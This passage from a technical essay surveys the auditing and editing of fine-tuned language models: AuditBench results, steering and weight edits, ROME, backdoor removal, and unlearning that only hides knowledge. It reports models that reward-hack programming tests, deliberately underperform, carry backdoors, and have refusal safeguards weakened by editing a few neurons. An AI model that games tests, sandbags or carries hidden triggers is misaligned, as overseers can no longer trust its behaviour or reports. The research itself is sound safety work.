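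An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box tools that used another model to generate many varied prompts, for example by starting the target's reply or having the target write the user's next message. With these, the agent succeeded between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time.

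White-box tools clearly beat plain questioning on only one of the four kinds of model. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations and given the weaker training, they changed the rate by less than a percentage point. For models given the stronger training, whether trained on documents or conversations, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

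Latents could still provide a useful clue. One model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. However, two of the black-box tools led to success in 15. An auditor can also see the right latent and still miss the behaviour. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed latents for competitive programming, but the agent did not work out what they meant.

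This benchmark is weak evidence against model diffing, because none of its white-box tools compared the altered model with the original. For instance, the sparse autoencoder listed the latents most active in the altered model, whether or not training had changed them. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that their models were trained narrowly and may be easier to audit than models whose faults arise more diffusely.

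Earlier audits reportedly had mixed results. Three of four human teams found a hidden reward-hacking objective in one model. In another exercise, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### What a clean result is worth

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem. Suppose that a model has a hidden harmful behaviour with probability p, and that the audit detects such a behaviour with probability d and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the behaviour is there is

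p(1 − d) / [ p(1 − d) + 1 − p ]

The table shows the result for p = 10%.

| Chance that the audit detects the behaviour | Chance that it is there after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 58%, the best average in AuditBench | 4.5% |
| 22%, the average for AuditBench's hardest models | 8.0% |
| 2%, if detection matches the share read in the example with 5,000 latents | 9.8% |

The AuditBench figures are optimistic because its agents always made ten guesses and never had to decide whether a model was clean. An auditor of an ordinary model also doesn't know d, since researchers have measured detection rates mainly on behaviours they planted themselves.

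Auditors can estimate how much of the difference between two models they have not yet examined by running Minder and colleagues' patching test with only the latents they have read. On Gemma, much of the KL divergence remained even with the full set of latents. Even if much less remained, auditors could still miss a rare behaviour. A behaviour that appears in one reply in 10,000 and adds 1 to the KL divergence there raises the average by only 0.0001. The test also covers only the layer and text the auditor chose.

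An audit that finds no instances of a behaviour can still put an upper limit on how common it is. If 30,000 replies to ordinary prompts contain nothing harmful, and the grading is reliable, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful replies on such prompts is below about 1 in 10,000. That limit holds whether the change is in five latents or 5,000, but it doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts.

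## What each answer means for editing a model

An auditor who finds an unwanted behaviour in a fine-tuned model will want the developer to remove it. The edit has to work on prompts that nobody used to make it, and keep working when users rephrase requests or train the model further. It also has to preserve the model's other abilities. These requirements conflict, since setting every weight to zero would remove the behaviour but also all of the model's abilities.

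If a few features account for the difference, a developer can hold their latents at zero, or at their values in the base model, while the model runs. The base values are safer, because the base model may use the same features for harmless purposes. Setting a latent for villains to zero could stop a misaligned model from threatening people, but could also make it worse at writing villains in stories. As Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRISP*, most edits based on sparse autoencoders act only while the model runs and don't permanently change it. Anyone who has the weights can therefore run the model without the edit.

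A developer can make such an edit permanent by writing it into the weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering direction into a separate rank-one change for each attention head or MLP neuron:

ΔWᵢ = sign(gᵢ) × max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)) × vᵢkᵢᵀ

Here gᵢ is a score for component i, ρ and α are constants, vᵢ is the direction the edit adds to the component's output, and kᵢ determines which inputs trigger it. If ρα is 0.3, a component with a score of 0.2 does not change, and one with a score of 0.5 changes in proportion to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The edit can therefore change only a few components even if the steering direction involves many latents.

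If the difference is a single direction u of length 1, the developer can remove it from every matrix W that adds to the model's activations:

W_new = W − u(uᵀW)

None of these matrices can then add anything along u. *WAQS* (2026) describes this as effectively uninstalling the behaviour, though the edit also removes whatever the base model used u for. Subtracting a task vector is the corresponding edit for a direction in the weights.

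Editing a model's weights can have the same effect as editing its activations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a small Qwen model, which tended to get stuck in loops, better at math by rewriting some of its MLP weights without any training. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026), ZhiW shows that the edit is equivalent to steering the activations along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on the activations themselves.

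If many small changes produce the behaviour together, the developer has no short list of features to edit, so retraining is the natural choice. A few hundred good examples were enough to re-align GPT-4o. Developers can also change the original training, which, like retraining, doesn't require knowing where in the model the changes are. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learn their task before they become misaligned, so stopping early avoids emergent misalignment in most cases and keeps over 90% of the task performance. Where developers could not stop early, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

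### Behaviours with a threshold

Suppose a developer removes features that carry 60% of the difference training made to a model. If training made the model's answers 50 words longer, and length rises in proportion to the difference, the edited model's answers will still be 20 words too long. Other behaviours appear only above a threshold, so the same edit can remove them completely or leave them unchanged.

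Let s be the model's score for complying with a harmful request minus its score for refusing. A model that always chooses the more likely option complies whenever s is above zero. In the table, training raises s by 5 in both models, and removing 60% of the difference lowers s by 3. The table's percentages are the chance that the model complies if it instead chooses at random according to its probabilities.

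| | Before training | After training | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −3 (5%) | +2 (88%) | −1 (27%) |
| Model B | −1 (27%) | +4 (98%) | +1 (73%) |

If both models pick the more likely option, the edit stops the behaviour in model A and leaves it unchanged in model B. If they choose randomly instead, the difference is smaller but still present.

Model A's success is also fragile. Before training, s had to rise by 3 for the model to comply, whereas after the edit a rise of 1 is enough. An unusual prompt or a little further training might raise it that much. A developer who tests only whether the behaviour has stopped would not notice how close it is to returning.

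Emergent misalignment may have such a threshold, because GPT-4o's toxic persona latent became more active with fewer bad training examples than were needed to produce misaligned replies.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Developers who locate a behaviour before editing it assume that the best place to edit it is where they found it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights.

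To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, but only 0.001 when the researchers add noise to the tokens for the name. They then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

tracing effect = [ p(noise, layers restored) − p(noise) ] / [ p(no noise) − p(noise) ]

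A score of 1 means that those layers carry enough information to recover the fact completely.

They then edited each fact with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. One such answer was that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They tried this at nine layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the false answer. If location mattered for editing, the edits should have worked best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

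Edits were not more successful at layers with larger tracing effects. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, because some layers are better to edit regardless of the fact. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, success was slightly lower for facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13).

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

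They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to what earlier layers computed, so an edit in one place can override information stored in another. They conclude that tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but not where to intervene. The experiments cover only two fairly small models and simple facts learned in pre-training. But Asiaee found a similar result in fine-tuned models, where adapters in the blocks with the most influential attention heads did no better than adapters in random blocks.

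Overriding a fact is also easier than removing it. A model that answers "Sweden" may still contain the information that the university is in Spain, and even the erasure test measured only how far the probability of the right answer fell. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) note that people can often recover erased knowledge with adversarial prompts or further training. They suspect this is partly because existing methods overlook the embedding layer, which turns each token into the model's first activations. If they are right, where a model is edited matters more for erasing knowledge than for overriding it.

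Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many neurons with related meanings, which may explain why they are hard to remove. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, removal required changing between 44 and 273 neurons, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026). After they changed the neurons that helped the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it wrongly named Borges instead of García Márquez. Borges fits the remaining clues because he was also a famous Latin American writer.

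### Editing with one direction

A task vector contains everything that training changed, including style and subject. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) cancel some of this by fine-tuning two copies of a model, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite. They subtract one task vector from the other:

w = τ₊ − τ₋

If the first vector is b + c and the second is −b + c, where b represents the behaviour and c represents a shift towards short answers that both datasets cause, then subtracting the second from the first cancels c and leaves w = 2b. Subtracting a multiple of w from the model's weights should then reduce the behaviour.

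Fierro and Roger used weight steering to reduce sycophancy and to make models misaligned. It often carried over to new kinds of prompts better than activation steering did, up to the point where general abilities began to suffer. It also removed some of the sycophancy that training on a particular task had introduced, while keeping the gains on that task. At high strengths, however, it also damages other abilities.

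The safe strength for activation steering is hard to know in advance because the usable range depends on the behaviour, the direction, the layer and the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) looks for the setting that changes a behaviour most while keeping losses on other tests within a limit.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports an attempt to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. The work was meant to help people who download altered versions of open models from strangers and can't tell whether they contain a backdoor. The researchers first built a general direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents, but steering with it worked no better than steering with random directions. No single steering vector switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

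The result fits other evidence that a direction can reveal a behaviour without controlling it. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. An edit that seems harmless on MMLU may therefore have side effects that show up only in longer replies.

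Retraining has had more success at removing several backdoors at once. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied three families of models with backdoors introduced during pre-training or continued pre-training. They found that training a model to ignore one trigger could also suppress other, untargeted backdoors. This suggests that the backdoors had something in common inside the model, although the training may just have made the model less sensitive to odd strings of text. The method still requires knowing one trigger, so it doesn't help a user who knows none.

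### Limiting what training can change

Some of the best results come from interventions during fine-tuning. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) first identify directions that stand for unwanted concepts. They remove these from the activations throughout training, replacing each activation h with

h − (u₁·h)u₁ − (u₂·h)u₂ − …

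where the directions u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular and have length 1. Training then has to find a way to fit the examples without using those concepts. The finished model runs normally, with nothing removed. This made misaligned replies about ten times rarer without reducing performance on the training task, and the researchers did not have to change the training data. They did have to know which concepts were unwanted. Removing too much can also prevent the model from learning what the developer wants, as when Nadaf's version of this idea stopped the model from learning the narrow task along with the misalignment.

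Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty is gentler because it leaves the features in place and restricts only how they change. For a latent whose rise causes misalignment, it adds

λ × max(z − z_base, 0)²

to the training loss, where z is the latent's activity in the model being trained and z_base is its activity in the original. They applied the penalty to just 20 latents. In a model trained on bad financial advice, it lowered misalignment from 40% to 21% at λ = 1,000, with almost no extra incoherence. At λ = 100,000 misalignment fell to 2.8%, but 12% of replies were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalized one avoided most of this cost, and misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%.

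Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared the penalty with four alternatives, including a limit on KL divergence and steering after training, and it prevented more misalignment for the same loss of task performance. Penalizing random latents, or the ones that had changed most, worked only partly or not at all. Causal tests therefore helped to find a good place to intervene, which they did not do for the facts in GPT-J.

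When misalignment returned after longer training, the researchers looked for the cause. Freezing the later layers did not prevent the return, so it did not depend on changes in those layers. Replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's at every token during generation eliminated the misbehaviour, so the cause was already present at that layer. A new search found other latents there that could steer the behaviour, and penalizing these along with the original set kept misalignment lower.

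Removing features from a finished model often works less well than removing them during training. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, studied small models that had learned to write insecure code from examples labelled with warnings not to use it. Setting four latents to zero while the model ran left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Fine-tuning with the same latents held at zero reduced it to 0%. Enkhbayar attributes the difference to other features, which compensate when only a few are removed at run time. Nadaf's experiments showed the same contrast. Enkhbayar's evidence is limited to models with at most 3 billion weights. The rate of zero may also mean that training suppressed more than the learned habit, since an untrained model in the study wrote insecure code 16.7% of the time.

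### Hidden or removed

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example, instead of a habit. They use a form of retraining called unlearning and usually judge it by the model's score on questions about the subject. In their second case study, Shone and Dunlap used WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test on computer security, to examine public models that had undergone unlearning. They conclude that most of the methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

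In the usual test, the model chooses among lettered options, and some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer's text. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. A low score on the usual test is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

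Other recent work supports this. In a controlled study at Microsoft Research, described in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), models that seemed to have forgotten information could still reveal it when the researchers changed the questions. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). *Erase or Hide?* explains how this can happen: widely used unlearning methods create neurons that suppress the target knowledge instead of erasing it, and much of it can then resurface in later training. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) makes the stronger claim that all existing unlearning techniques are easy to reverse.

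Deeb and Roger ran a stricter test in 2024, described in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. They fine-tuned a model on some of the facts it should have lost, then checked whether its accuracy on the others rose. Because the facts are independent, the others can't be inferred from the ones used in training, so a rise means the information must still have been in the weights. In their experiments, accuracy on the other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

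An unlearned model of this kind resembles model A after its edit, with the behaviour just below a threshold. The change that suppresses the knowledge may be small and easy to locate, while the knowledge remains spread over many neurons. Comparing the model before and after unlearning would then show how the knowledge was hidden, but undoing the change would bring the knowledge back.

### Easy to edit, easy to tamper with

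Concentration in a few features can help a developer remove a fault, but it can also help someone else remove a safeguard. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* reports that weakening a small set of neurons makes several chat models refuse less often without changing their MMLU scores. Developers would therefore like faults to be concentrated and safeguards to be spread out, but ordinary training doesn't let them choose.

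How much this matters depends on who has the weights. When a company runs a model on its own computers, users can't edit it, so the company gets most of the benefit of a concentrated difference and little of the risk. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can undo its edits, which is easier if they know where to look.

Spreading a safeguard over many components may not protect it either. DPO made GPT-2 less toxic by slightly changing many neurons, yet Lee and colleagues restored the toxicity by strengthening the inputs to just seven neurons. The model could still produce toxic text, and that ability was concentrated enough to switch back on. Resistance to tampering seems to depend more on whether the suppressed ability is gone than on how widely the safeguard is spread.

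Developers might do better to decide where knowledge goes before training begins. Anthropic and AE Studio have tested a method called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), which trains knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses into removable parts of the model. One training run could then produce a version that can discuss advanced virology, for use by a vetted laboratory, and another that can't. If the separation works, someone with only the second version can't restore the missing module by reversing an edit and would have to teach the model the subject again. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models. Deeb and Roger's test could show whether the rest of the model had also learned some of the knowledge.
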